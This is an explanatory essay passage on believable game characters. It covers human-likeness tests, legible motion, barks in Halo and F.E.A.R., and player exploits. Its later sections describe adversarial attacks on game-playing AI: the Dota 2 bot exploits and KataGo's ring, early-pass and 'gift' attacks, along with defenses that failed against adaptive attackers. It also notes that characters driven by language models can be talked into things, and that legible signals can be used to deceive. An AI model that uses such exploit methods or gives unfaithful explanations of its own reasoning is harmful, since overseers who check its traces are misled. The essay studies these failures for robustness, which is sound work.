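Copying also raises the question of whether a bot should get credit for somebody else's behavior. Polceanu and colleagues acknowledge that MirrorBot borrows its humanness from real people. Hingston had answered this question in principle before MirrorBot existed. His test concerns the result, so no internal method counts as cheating. That answer is sound for a test of whether a bot can pass as human, but it doesn't help with believability in the wider sense, because a character that copies whoever is nearest has no visible aim of its own. A prison guard who copied the player's every hop might seem to be controlled by a person, but wouldn't be believable as a guard.

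Hingston also considered whether his test was too narrow. The philosopher Keith Gunderson had objected that Turing's original test shows only that a machine can do one thing, hold a conversation, and Hingston acknowledged that the objection could apply to his contest too. He answered that playing like a person takes many abilities, including finding the way, choosing weapons, tracking opponents and hiding. He accepted a reviewer's point that social context and story affect who seems human, and proposed longer rounds, team play and limited chat for later contests. An experiment he ran with Bhuman Soni gave some evidence that resemblance matters to players, because people found bots trained on recordings of human play both more humanlike and more fun than the standard scripted ones. The narrower meaning of believability therefore has a practical use for opponents that stand in for human players.

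### Human-likeness tests since BotPrize

Most later studies replaced the judge in the match with a person watching video. *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (2010) observes that a player can actively test a character, while a spectator notices more detail. Using spectators is also cheaper, but still too slow for judging a program after every round of training. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) therefore proposed training a second program to predict how humanlike people would find a character's movement. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues returned to human judges and collected hundreds of assessments. The judges could not reliably tell videos of the team's agent navigating a game from videos of a person doing so, though they could with the simpler agents used for comparison.

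Methods that replay human movement have also developed. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to control a simulated hand that opens doors and hammers nails. They reduced recordings of people to a limited set of short movement sequences, then used rewards to train the agent to choose among them, so it could pursue its task only through humanlike movements. Viewers could easily tell ordinary trained agents from people but struggled to do so with these agents.

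A follow-up, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), shows a weakness in such tests. The researchers ranked each agent's 25 attempts by success and human-likeness, then showed their 22 viewers clips from the best five. This treats all the agents equally, but a player also sees the other 20 attempts, and in 2008 a single collision with a wall could expose a bot.

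Bots also pass as human more easily with people than with statistical classifiers. For *Tactical Troops*, Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a program to identify human players from match records. It identified 81 percent of the human players, and 87 percent of the players it labeled human were human. They suggest that the harder it is to build a humanlike bot for a game, the easier it is to detect one. In rock-paper-scissors, random choice is a legitimate strategy, so almost nothing distinguishes a bot from a human.

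That may help explain a result from chess, where judges have far less to go on than when they watch a character move around an arena. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), twelve skilled players identified the program in 39 percent of trials, less often than they would have by guessing. The program had not trained on human moves. Another version, which received verbal summaries of the position, was identified in 72 percent of trials.

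People seem more human when they are not always pursuing a goal. Świechowski and Ślęzak mention *Diablo* players who ran about drawing shapes with the trail of ice their characters left. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) tested a related idea with 94 participants by adding habits to an agent that otherwise acted only on its goals. Participants found the version with habits more humanlike. Compared with records of real human behavior, that version won 43.4 percent of comparisons of written behavior and 46.3 percent of comparisons of movement, where perfect imitation would win half.

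*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) had 15 people play a team combat game against three kinds of opponent. Nine thought the most humanlike opponents were those that used a language model to make plans and a trained policy to carry them out. Five chose the agents that used only a trained policy, and one chose the authored behavior tree. Strength doesn't explain this ranking, since the behavior tree won 13.3 percent of its matches against people and the policy alone won 1.1 percent. However, the study tested only one behavior tree with a small group of players, who rated none of the three kinds of opponent better than neutral for human-likeness.

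Few of these tests measure the kind of believability that matters for a shopkeeper or a dog. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) comes closer, with a questionnaire about characters in virtual reality. Players gave the characters good marks, above 7.5, for intelligence and overall believability. The lowest mark, 5.34, was for agency, the quality closest to a character having its own aims. Perhaps players need less evidence of a character's aims than the definition requires. Or they may have been rating how well the characters talked, since the developers had put nearly all their effort into speech and thought. The developers also admit that some of the questions did not suit their game.

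## Showing the player what a character intends

A character's aims make it more believable only if the player notices them. The argument for authored behavior relies on this, since its second premise is that the player's experience depends on what the player perceives. If a soldier retreats for a clever reason but the player sees only a soldier running away, the reason adds nothing to the player's experience. Roboticists have defined the problem more exactly than game developers have, because a person working next to a robot arm needs to see what it is reaching for.

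### Expected paths and revealing paths

*Legibility* is how easily an observer can infer a character's aim from what it does and says. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes it from predictability. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, which means that *P*(*ξ* | *g*), the probability of the path *ξ* given the goal *g*, is high. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the path seen so far, which means that *P*(*g* | *ξ* up to time *t*) is high.

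*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a score for the legibility of a whole movement:

∫ *P*(*g* | *ξ* up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

This is a weighted average, over the movement, of the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal. The weight *f*(*t*) is larger at the start, because an observer who becomes certain of the goal only as the hand closes on the cup learns it too late to use it.

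Suppose a prison guard is about to walk to an alarm 12 meters straight ahead of him. A medicine cabinet hangs on the same wall, 5 meters to the right of the alarm and 13 meters from the guard. The player knows that the guard wants one or the other and at first thinks both equally likely. People expect a walker to avoid detours, so assume that each extra meter makes a path *e* (about 2.7) times less probable.

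If the guard walks straight toward the alarm, he has covered 6 meters at the halfway point. The cabinet is then 7.81 meters away, so going there would take 13.81 meters in all, a detour of 0.81 meters. The odds in favor of the alarm are *e*^0.81 to 1, which is a probability of 0.69. If he instead passes 2.5 meters to the left of the halfway point before turning toward the alarm, his route is 13 meters long, a detour of 1 meter. A route to the cabinet through the same point would be 16.1 meters, a detour of 3.1 meters. The difference between the detours is now 2.1 meters, which raises the probability of the alarm to 0.89 and makes the bent path more legible than the straight one. However, the bent path is less predictable, because a player who already knew where the guard was going would consider it only 37 percent as probable as the straight one.

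Dragan and colleagues also built their models on the idea that observers expect an agent to move efficiently, and their experiments confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. In the guard's case, the formula implies that a wider swing is always more legible. If he passes 8 meters to the left, he walks 20 meters instead of 12, and the probability reaches 0.97. But in *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggeration helped people only up to a limit, beyond which they became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

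To predict a character's next action, a player has to guess its goal and know what a character with that goal does. In symbols, *P*(next action | what the player has seen) is the sum, over all possible goals, of *P*(goal | seen) × *P*(next action | goal, seen). Legibility improves the first factor, and predictability, as roboticists use the term, improves the second. A character can be good at one and poor at the other. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) mentions robots that have an obvious goal but violate expectations by jittering or abruptly replanning.

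### Speech, posture and warning

Game characters, unlike robot arms, can use speech to show what they intend. A *bark* is a short spoken line triggered by an event, such as "Grenade!" or "I'm hit!" Designers use barks to explain the characters' actions to the player. Dill points out that the characters don't need speech themselves, because the software passes messages between them directly. Some games use pictures for the same purpose. *The Sims*, a game about running a household, puts icons over its characters' heads to show their internal states. The puzzled icon in *Creatures* revealed less, because it showed that a creature had changed its mind but not why.

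A character's body can also show its intentions. A soldier who crouches as he walks is sneaking, and one who turns his head to follow the player has noticed him.

*Telegraphing* means giving a visible or audible warning before an action takes effect. An ogre that raises its club for 0.8 seconds before striking gives the player that long to respond. A player who needs 0.25 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to dodge has 0.25 seconds to spare. If the wind-up lasts only 0.5 seconds, the player can't dodge on sight and must learn the ogre's rhythm instead. Designers can change the length of the wind-up without changing anything else in the ogre's behavior.

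A long wind-up is not enough if the player can't tell which attack is coming. Suppose the ogre also has a sideways sweep that calls for a different dodge, and both attacks start with the same 0.3 seconds of movement. Once the player can tell them apart, he has only 0.5 seconds left, which is too little. The designer can lengthen the wind-up or make the two movements differ from the start, as the guard did by bending his path.

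### The design of *Halo*'s enemies

At the 2002 Game Developers Conference, Bungie developers Chris Butcher and Jaime Griesemer described how they had applied such methods in *Halo*, a shooter in which the player fights an alliance of alien species. They opened by admitting that they didn't know how to make enemies intelligent. According to their speaking notes, which are online as *They're Random, Baby!*, they could only offer advice on making enemies *appear* intelligent. *The Illusion of Intelligence*, the slides for the talk, sets the goals of making enemies intelligible, interactive and unpredictable.

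A character was intelligible only if players could follow its thinking, so the developers rejected hidden states, which are facts inside the software that affect behavior but that players can't see. According to the notes, the smartest AI in the world is useless if the player can't tell what it is thinking. Most decisions followed simple cause and effect, and the team gave each one its own animation and line of speech. Each species also had a single strong trait. Grunts, the small foot soldiers, are cowards, and Elites, their leaders, are aggressive and seldom hide unless the player does. The developers found that such caricatures were easier to design than complex portraits and made new behavior easier for players to interpret. In terms of the formula above, a player who knows that Grunts are cowards has a good estimate of what a threatened Grunt will do.

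An interactive enemy was an enemy the player could impress, fool and thwart. The player can only fool an enemy that can be wrong, so each character had its own sight, hearing and memory rather than access to everything in the game. Thwarting an enemy meant pushing it to a breaking point, where it fled, fell back or charged in a rage.

To keep unpredictability from obscuring what characters intend, Butcher and Griesemer discarded randomness in *Halo*. They kept each reaction predictable and let variety come from small differences in position and timing and from the player, who acts differently on each attempt. They also relied on emergent behavior, building a detailed simulation in which events such as a gunshot or a death set off reactions. Their closing advice was to "make sure it stays fun and comprehensible". *Halo* is thus a poor example of purely authored behavior, because its developers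 wrote the reactions but let the battles emerge from them.

The speech system drew on the same events. Being hurt, seeing an enemy, throwing a grenade or running for cover could each prompt a line. Hundreds of these events occurred every second, so the software filtered them by priority, context, relevance and whether the remark would be repetitive. It then picked a type of remark at random, and a character nearby could reply. The system had 57 events, 166 types of dialogue, 12 speaking characters and 5,147 recorded lines, or about 430 lines per character. *Halo Developer Diary, Part Three* (Wu, 2001) quotes Griesemer explaining before the game's release that the software tracked who had hurt whom and with what weapon, so a character could shout "Eat lead" without any risk that he was holding a flamethrower. The slides add that the lines were for flavor only and did not direct the fight.

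### What *Halo*'s playtesters noticed

For each playtest, Bungie brought in 25 to 35 people who had never played the game and were not devoted gamers. They played for an hour while the designers watched, then filled out a survey. According to the notes, the most useful result was a list of things to avoid, and the first item on it was subtlety.

In *Halo*, Grunts run away when an Elite dies. At first nobody noticed, so the team kept adding clues. In the finished game, every Grunt runs every time an Elite is killed, screaming and waving its hands above its head. About half the time, one of them shouts, "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The speakers still estimated that fewer than a third of players realized the Grunts were running because the Elite had died.

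Damian Isla, who was responsible for the AI of the next two *Halo* games, remembered the same behavior as a success. Game Developer quotes him as saying that subtlety "flies straight over the player's head" in a gun battle, and that the Grunts' running away worked because it was so exaggerated. Both accounts may be right. A player can easily see that a screaming Grunt wants to get away, but to connect this to the death of an Elite several meters away, he must have noticed both events and their order. Showing what a character wants may be much easier than showing why it started wanting it. Neither man gave a measured figure, though, and the estimate of a third is a guess by people who had watched a lot of playtests.

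Playtesters also mistook intended behavior for faults. Early enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognizing him as a threat, so that he could strike first or slip away. Players thought the pause was a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character. But a pause can work if players want the advantage it gives them. In a fan-site post, *Teaming Up with Halo's AI*, Wu (2007) says that giving the enemy snipers in *Halo 3* a similar delay turned one of the most frustrating parts of *Halo 2* into a far more enjoyable one. This is one fan's opinion, but it is plausible because a sniper who fires without delay gives the player no chance to react.

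The best-known numbers from the talk come from two tests, one in which players met weak enemies and one in which they met tough ones.

| Players' answers | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

The percentages fit groups of 25 and 28 players. If those were the sizes, 2 players called the weak enemies very intelligent and 12 called the tough ones that, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Butcher and Griesemer concluded that players think tougher enemies are smarter. According to the notes, players also assume easy enemies are dumb.

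This supports the second premise, but it doesn't prove that the players were under an illusion. An enemy that dies in one second has no time to take cover, throw a grenade or retreat, while one that survives for ten can do all three. Players who faced tough enemies may therefore have seen more intelligent behavior as well as a harder fight, and the slides list the enemies' lifespan alongside these results. If the tests took place at different stages of development, other improvements to the game could also have contributed. To separate the effects, Bungie could have shown players recordings of equal length and asked them to rate the enemies without fighting them.

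The result also bears on how developers make enemies easier for beginners. Giving enemies less health may make them look stupid. Limiting how many attack at once, or giving them bad aim, leaves each enemy alive long enough to show what it can do.

The setting also matters, because a fight in a corridor leaves enemies nothing clever to do. Bungie's designers built connected spaces where enemies and the player could flank each other and the player could watch how the enemies responded. They also adjusted distances, because enemies under fire from a sniper seemed oblivious to danger. The enemies' strategic purposes were "mostly faked". The designers found that players assumed enemies standing near a power switch knew they were there to protect it, and kept assuming so until the enemies did something to disprove it.

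### How *F.E.A.R.*'s soldiers seemed to coordinate

Enemy soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* talk constantly over their radios. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Why F.E.A.R.'s AI is still the best in first-person shooters* (2017) recounts that one calls out "He's flanking us" when the player moves around the squad, and another shouts "I've got nowhere to go!" when he can't find a safe position. In a GameSpot designer diary, the game's makers claimed that the enemies worked together so realistically that players might compare the fighting to a good multiplayer match.

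Orkin, who built the system, was more modest when he addressed other developers. TechRepublic's *Video games and the current state of AI* quotes him as saying that the game had no complex squad behaviors at all. One part of the software made simple decisions for a squad, each soldier made his own decisions, and situations that looked like complex tactics emerged from the combination.

Suppose the squad software orders a soldier to new cover, and a wall blocks the direct way. His own route-finding takes him around the back, and he appears at the player's side. This looks like a flanking attack, though nobody planned one. If another soldier now shouts an order to go around, the first soldier seems to be obeying it. One player wrote on a forum that the soldiers not only give orders, "they actually DO what they're told!" Orkin called this smoke and mirrors, since the software chose the soldiers'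 lines only after it had chosen their actions.

The coordination was at least partly real, because the squad software did direct several soldiers at once. Speech helped the player notice it. He could dismiss two soldiers moving at the same moment as coincidence, but not if he had just heard one speak to the other. Sturtevant's university lecture *Video Game AI* mentions another of the game's techniques, which was to replace remarks with exchanges. A wounded soldier who announces that he has been shot is talking to himself, but if a comrade asks for his status and he answers, they sound like members of a squad.

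Orkin later summed up the approach as "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen." In *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, he wrote that developers remember the game for its planner, but that, judging by reviews and forums, the squad behavior stood out to players. He did not compare the game with a version in which the soldiers were silent. A studio could do this easily by having two groups of testers play the same fights, one with the voices turned off.

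### Complex processes that look simple

The opposite failure is a character whose elaborate reasoning the audience never sees. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a scholar of digital media, named it after Tale-Spin, a story generator that James Meehan wrote in the 1970s. Tale-Spin's characters make nested plans. A bird who is asked where to find berries may consider what the asker will do with the answer, what she could get in return and whether to lie. A separate program called Mumble then turned the events into English. *The Tale-Spin Effect* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) quotes a passage in which Tom offers Wilma a worm if she will tell him where there are some berries. The next sentence reports that Wilma was inclined to lie. Mumble described a character's walk down one hall after another, but it printed none of Wilma's deliberation, so to a reader her choice could just as well have been random.

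Wardrip-Fruin contrasts this with the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing the user's sentences. Eliza seems complex at first, but users who keep talking to it soon find out how simple it is. Tale-Spin is more complex than it seems, and its users can't discover this because they interact with it only by choosing from narrow menus. He thinks hidden complexity like Tale-Spin's is at least as common in digital media as the Eliza effect.

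It also happens in commercial games. *The Sims 2* had an intricate model of which urinal a man would choose, based on where other men were standing and his personality. The model didn't reliably produce the responses the developers wanted, so they replaced it with a random choice. *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006* records that players were just as happy to make up stories about the random version. Brown, who worked on the game, concluded that players usually mistake complicated hidden computation for randomness and that developers shouldn't bother with it. Isla had a similar worry about the *Halo* sequels. In *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, Isla (2005) counted "a murky experience for the player" as the worst consequence of making a character's brain more complex.

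Wardrip-Fruin would rather show the process than delete it, but admits that showing it is hard. Tale-Spin would have to store the inferences its characters made and then pick out the ones worth telling. Without such a display, sensible behavior can look like a malfunction, as when a villager steals food and the player never learns that he was hungry.

Brown's advice suits *The Sims* better than it suits most games. He conceded that in an aimless sandbox something interesting has to happen, but it hardly matters what, because players write the story themselves. The studio moved to longer-term planning for *The Sims 3*. The advice also goes further than its premise supports. Players respond to what they perceive, but a process they can't see may still affect what they perceive. In the strategy game *Kohan 2*, which Dill worked on, the computer opponent cheated by using the game's data on where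 good things were. Every 30 seconds, it had a random chance of sending explorers to one of those places. No reviewer detected the cheat, but several of the intelligent behaviors they praised were side effects of it and of another hidden cheat. Developers can therefore test a hidden process by removing it and seeing whether players miss anything, as the *Sims* developers did with the urinals.

### Explanations that need not be true

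A bark has to fit what the player can see, but it doesn't have to give the cause of the action, and sometimes the cause it gives is false. The last soldier left in a *F.E.A.R.* squad would call for reinforcements, and players who soon met a fresh squad rushing toward them assumed the call had brought it. According to *Monolith's Jeff Orkin pulls the veil back*, a forum repost of a report on Orkin's talk, the second squad was there whether or not anybody had called for it.

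Not all barks are false in this way. If "I've got nowhere to go!" plays only when a soldier's search for cover has failed, it is a *faithful* explanation, meaning that it states what actually determined his behavior. Telegraphing is almost guaranteed to be faithful, since raising the club is the beginning of the blow. Players can learn from faithful signals. If a soldier shouts that he is reloading only when he is, a player who attacks on hearing the shout will always catch him reloading. But if the sound designer also plays the line when the soldier ducks for other reasons, so that it is true only half the time, the player will soon ignore it.

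A false explanation does more harm when it concerns a cause. Suppose a soldier with three bullets left retreats because the score for reloading is high, but the dialogue system notices the player's shotgun and makes him shout that he is outgunned. The player believes him and carries the shotgun everywhere. The next soldier has a full magazine and does not retreat. The line made the first soldier's retreat believable, but it made the player worse at predicting what other soldiers would do. A developer can check for this by changing only the stated cause. If the soldier still retreats when the player holds a pistol, the shotgun was not the reason.

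The mathematics of legibility can also be used to mislead, because it describes how to raise the probability that an observer assigns to a goal, whether or not that goal is the real one. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same formalism to deception. The prison guard could walk the path that best suggests the cabinet, then turn to the alarm at the last moment.

In a game, a false reason that players enjoy may be better than a true one that bores them, but this doesn't hold for the reasoning traces that people use to check AI agents. Even in a game, the false reason is useless to the programmer. If *F.E.A.R.*'s soldiers run the wrong way, their shouts don't show why, because the software chose the words after it chose the direction.

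## Predictable behavior and the players who exploit it

A player who can trust a soldier's shout of "Reloading!" knows when to charge. Designers usually want players to learn such cues. But players can also exploit reliable behavior. A player who discovers that the soldiers never look up can shoot them all from a balcony.

### Why players benefit from foresight

In *Good AI is Predictable*, Steckly (2016), an independent developer then working on a heist game, argued that a good character does roughly what the player expects. Like Dill, he believed that characters exist to make a game interesting. He thought the main difference between an enemy and a pit of spikes was that the enemy had more complicated rules. In the *Mario* games, players have to judge where to jump when they reach a pit and when to jump when they meet a goomba, a small walking enemy.

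Goombas are completely predictable, but Super Mario games are not trivially easy, because a player who knows what an enemy will do still has to time the response. In slower games, players often lack full knowledge of the situation and can still make mistakes.

Predictable reactions also make longer plans possible. Suppose a player has to distract three guards in turn by throwing bottles. The plan works 86 percent of the time if each guard goes to look 95 percent of the time, but only 34 percent of the time if each goes 70 percent of the time. In the second case, the player will probably hide in a bush until the guards leave. Steckly says that unpredictable characters encourage this sort of caution. He thinks most players find it boring but almost always choose whatever is most likely to succeed.

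Players who can foresee a character's reaction can also manipulate it, and tricking a character makes them feel intelligent, as long as the character seemed intelligent beforehand. Steckly adds that predictable characters look smarter because people judge a creature's intelligence by whether it responds correctly to what happens around it, though he offers no playtests to support this. He exempts characters that stand in for human players, so his claim is consistent with the 2008 BotPrize, where judges took predictability as a sign of a bot.

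### How cheese works

Players use the word *cheese* for a repeatable trick that beats a game's characters without the skill the designers meant to test. The trick usually exploits a rule that works well in ordinary situations.

A *safe spot* is a place from which the player can attack without danger. For example, an ogre with a club finds its way using a map of the ground it can walk on. If the player climbs a rock that isn't on this map, the software finds no route to the player. Unless a developer has programmed a response to this case, the ogre stands at the foot of the rock while the player kills it with arrows.

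Luring enemies one at a time works because each enemy notices the player only within a certain distance. The player steps just inside one enemy's range, retreats around a corner and kills it when it follows. In the earlier example, eight enemies attacking together killed the player in under three seconds. A player who lures the same eight out one at a time kills them all and finishes with half his health.

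Designers often make enemies give up a chase once they are a certain distance from their post, so that a crowd doesn't follow the player across the map. If that distance is 30 meters, a player who runs as fast as the enemies can sprint through a camp and out the other side. The enemies turn back before they catch him, and he reaches the treasure without a fight.

A well-known example comes from the role-playing game *Skyrim* (2011). A shopkeeper objects if he sees the player steal, but the player can lower a bucket over his head and then empty the shop. The game apparently checks whether anything blocks a character's view of the thief, and the bucket blocks the shopkeeper's view in every direction. No rule makes him take it off. In GamesRadar's *Ex-Skyrim lead says Bethesda never even tried to put a bucket on*, Bruce Nesmith, who helped lead the game's development, says the trick was an accident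 and that he doesn't think anybody tried it before release. The trick was therefore emergent behavior that the designers had not predicted, but any player could soon rely on it.

Players discovered almost immediately that they could block a character's view by putting a bucket over its head. In the forum thread *Crime trick, you won't believe this :)* (2011), one player praised the characters' line of sight and called the bucket's effect completely realistic. He thought the flaw was that the characters let a stranger walk up and cover their eyes, which no real person would allow.

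Characters driven by language models give players another opening, since players can talk them into things.

### Two doors and one guard

Suppose a prison has two doors and one guard, who picks a door to watch at random each night, with a 70 percent chance of picking door A. Players who try door A get through 30 percent of the time, while those who try door B get through 70 percent of the time. Once players know this, they all use door B.

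If the guard watches door A with probability *p*, a player who picks the better door succeeds with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. This chance is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where each door works half the time and knowing the guard's habits doesn't help. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's *exploitability* as how much better a player can do with the best reply to that policy than against perfect play. For a guard who watches one door 70 percent of the time, this is 0.7 − 0.5, or 20 percentage points, and for a guard who watches each door half the time, it is zero.

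A guard can be unexploitable without dividing his time equally between the doors. If the prize behind door A is worth twice the prize behind door B, he should watch door A two-thirds of the time. The player's average gain is then 2 × 1/3 at door A and 1 × 2/3 at door B, so the player again has no reason to prefer either.

A single player may take a while to notice a bias. Over twenty nights, a guard who watches door A on 70 percent of nights will watch it fourteen times on average, but an unbiased guard would watch it at least that often about 6 percent of the time. When a thousand players pool what they see, the pattern is obvious on the first day.

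Another reason players find tricks that developers miss is that there are far more players than testers. Suppose someone playing normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of stumbling on a particular trick. Ten testers who each play for 500 hours have about a 39 percent chance of finding it. If 100,000 people buy the game and play for ten hours each, they will find it about a hundred times, and only one of them has to post a video for others to learn it. The characters' policy stays fixed until the studio changes it, so the trick keeps working until then.

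The 50 percent guard prevents exploitation, but it also removes what Steckly values, because no amount of watching, thought or practice improves the player's chances. A designer can restore some skill by letting the guard choose at random and then giving the player a clue to the choice. If the guard coughs now and then at his post, a player who creeps close enough to listen can learn which door is free, at the risk of meeting the guard on the way. The player has to work out the answer each night because he can't memorize it from a forum.

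### Remedies and what they cost

Randomness works best when the player gets some warning of which option is coming. Without a warning, it makes plans fail for no reason the player can see and encourages the caution that Steckly dislikes. Randomness also does little about safe spots, because an ogre that chooses at random among three attacks still can't hit a player on top of the rock if none of the attacks reaches that high.

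Another remedy is to let characters remember earlier tricks, but the simplest memory may be worse than none. If the prison guard always watches the door that the player used last, the player can alternate between doors and get through every time, compared with 70 percent of the time against a guard with no memory. A guard who weighs the last ten nights is harder to fool, but his behavior now depends on a hidden state, which *Halo*'s developers avoided because players can't follow it. A bark such as "He came through the kitchen last time" would help, but designers would have to record it and make sure that it is true.

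Limits on repetition are easier to explain to the player. Steckly says that a player should not be able to distract the same enemy with a noise as often as he likes and get the same effect each time. For instance, a guard might search for 20 seconds after the first bottle, 10 after the second and not at all after the third. A player who needs 25 seconds to pick a lock must then make good use of both the first and second bottles. But the limit has to be visible, or the guard's lack of response to the third bottle will look like a bug. The limit also restricts players who used the trick as the designer intended just as much as those who exploited it.

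Some enemies change their behavior when they are near defeat. The ogre might start throwing rocks once it is down to a quarter of its health, so a safe spot is no longer safe. This gives beginners time to learn the simpler attacks, but the change comes late. If the ogre has 400 health, the player on the rock has already taken off 300 without risk. The change also makes the fight harder for honest players, because what they have learned stops working just when they are about to win. The ogre should probably pick up a rock and roar before throwing the first one, to warn them.

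A studio can also patch the game after release, once it knows which tricks players use. It then has to keep paying people who understand the characters' code, and a fix can hurt players who weren't exploiting anything. For example, making enemies chase players twice as far before giving up stops people from sprinting through camps, but it also stops a weak player from escaping a fight he didn't want.

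When designers close one loophole, players may just find another. In the space game *Starfield*, characters treat dragging an object out of sight as theft. Film Stories describes how a player got around this by pushing a rifle along the floor with a held bin, which the game doesn't count as stealing. The rule came with a new game rather than a patch to an existing one, but the example shows how hard it is to keep players from a goal by banning particular ways of reaching it.

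### Would learned opponents solve the problem?

A program that learns by playing against itself millions of times can have exploitable weaknesses, just as one with hand-written rules can. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably converge on a policy that nobody can exploit, the equivalent of the 50 percent guard. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions instead of two doors, and a real program visits very few of them.

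In August 2017, the AI company OpenAI gave players an early chance to test the idea on a bot that had learned to play one-on-one *Dota 2*, a battle game that normally has five players a side. The bot beat several leading professionals, including Sumail, who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament try to beat the bot by any means, and that they played over 1,000 games.

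Some players beat the *Dota 2* bot, in three ways. One was to lure its creeps, small soldiers that follow simple rules. A player could get them to give chase as soon as they appeared, and lead dozens of them around the map until the bot's tower fell. Others bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, killed it early and used that advantage to kill it again. Several strong players landed three to five difficult attacks in quick succession, which takes a lot of skill and hardly counts as an exploit.

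Earlier that week, a professional player called Pajkatt had beaten the bot with an unusual early purchase. OpenAI then included that purchase among the ones the bot could face in training, and suggested that similar changes to training would fix the other exploits. The company did not expect this to be enough for the five-player game, where a bot must handle situations it has never seen.

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, more systematically. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for how it would play in any position, but had no access to the numbers inside the network.

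The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training it took about 20 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. After the researchers forbade such passes, further training produced a better attack. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until the attacker could capture the whole group.

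The attacker is not good at Go, even though it beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. *Human games*, a collection of game records from the project, includes a convincing win over the attacker by Tony Wang, a novice, although the attacker was modeling him as a version of KataGo. Strong human players can also learn the ring trick and use it to beat KataGo themselves.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, thinks the network learned a shortcut for judging groups of stones. In a comment under *Go has been un-solved*, he estimated that a simple rule of this kind would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and said he was over 70 percent confident in the general explanation. Rings seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so self-play training would have done little to correct the shortcut. Similarly, testers of commercial games can miss exploits that involve standing on rocks because they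 rarely do that in normal play.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings in them. This soon stopped the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved networks and tried two defenses of their own (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). In the first, attacker and defender took turns improving for nine rounds. For the second, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, the type behind most language models.

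The table gives both research teams' results. KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before each move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network becomes superhuman at 64 positions per move.

| Version under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, early passes forbidden | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 network | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
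| December 2023 network | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defense | New ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defense | Same as above | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The transformer result weakens the part of Wu's explanation about the type of network, but not the part about scarce examples. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defense research, Wu wrote that rings have an enormous number of variations, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights between large groups doesn't seem to carry over well enough to rings.

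The defenses gave some protection. More search made some attacks less successful, and new attackers needed more computing than before. *Beyond the Board* reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 percent to 27 percent when KataGo examined sixteen times as many positions. But results against the nine-round defender show that a single test can be misleading. One attacker won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 positions, which might suggest that the defense had held, yet a different attacker won 42 percent at 65,536.

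These attackers had advantages that ordinary players lack, above all a private copy of the opponent that they could query as often as they liked. But people later carried out several of the attacks by hand. Wu said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The worst cases matter a great deal to a game studio because players will share them.

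In the final version of their paper, published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still concluded that no defense withstood an attacker that could adapt to it. KataGo has since improved. Its training site announced very strong new networks in March and April 2026, and transformer versions followed that summer. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that these versions misread complicated fights less often. No published test seems to show whether ring attacks still beat the new networks, but they may still work, given the earlier transformer's 78 percent loss rate.

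In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, showed that a person can also benefit from studying KataGo without such a trick. He prepared for months and won a three-game match 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He began each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move. Press accounts describe his play as ordinary and very accurate. In the second game he followed a sequence of more than 50 moves without error, then won a fight in the center that he had planned to avoid.

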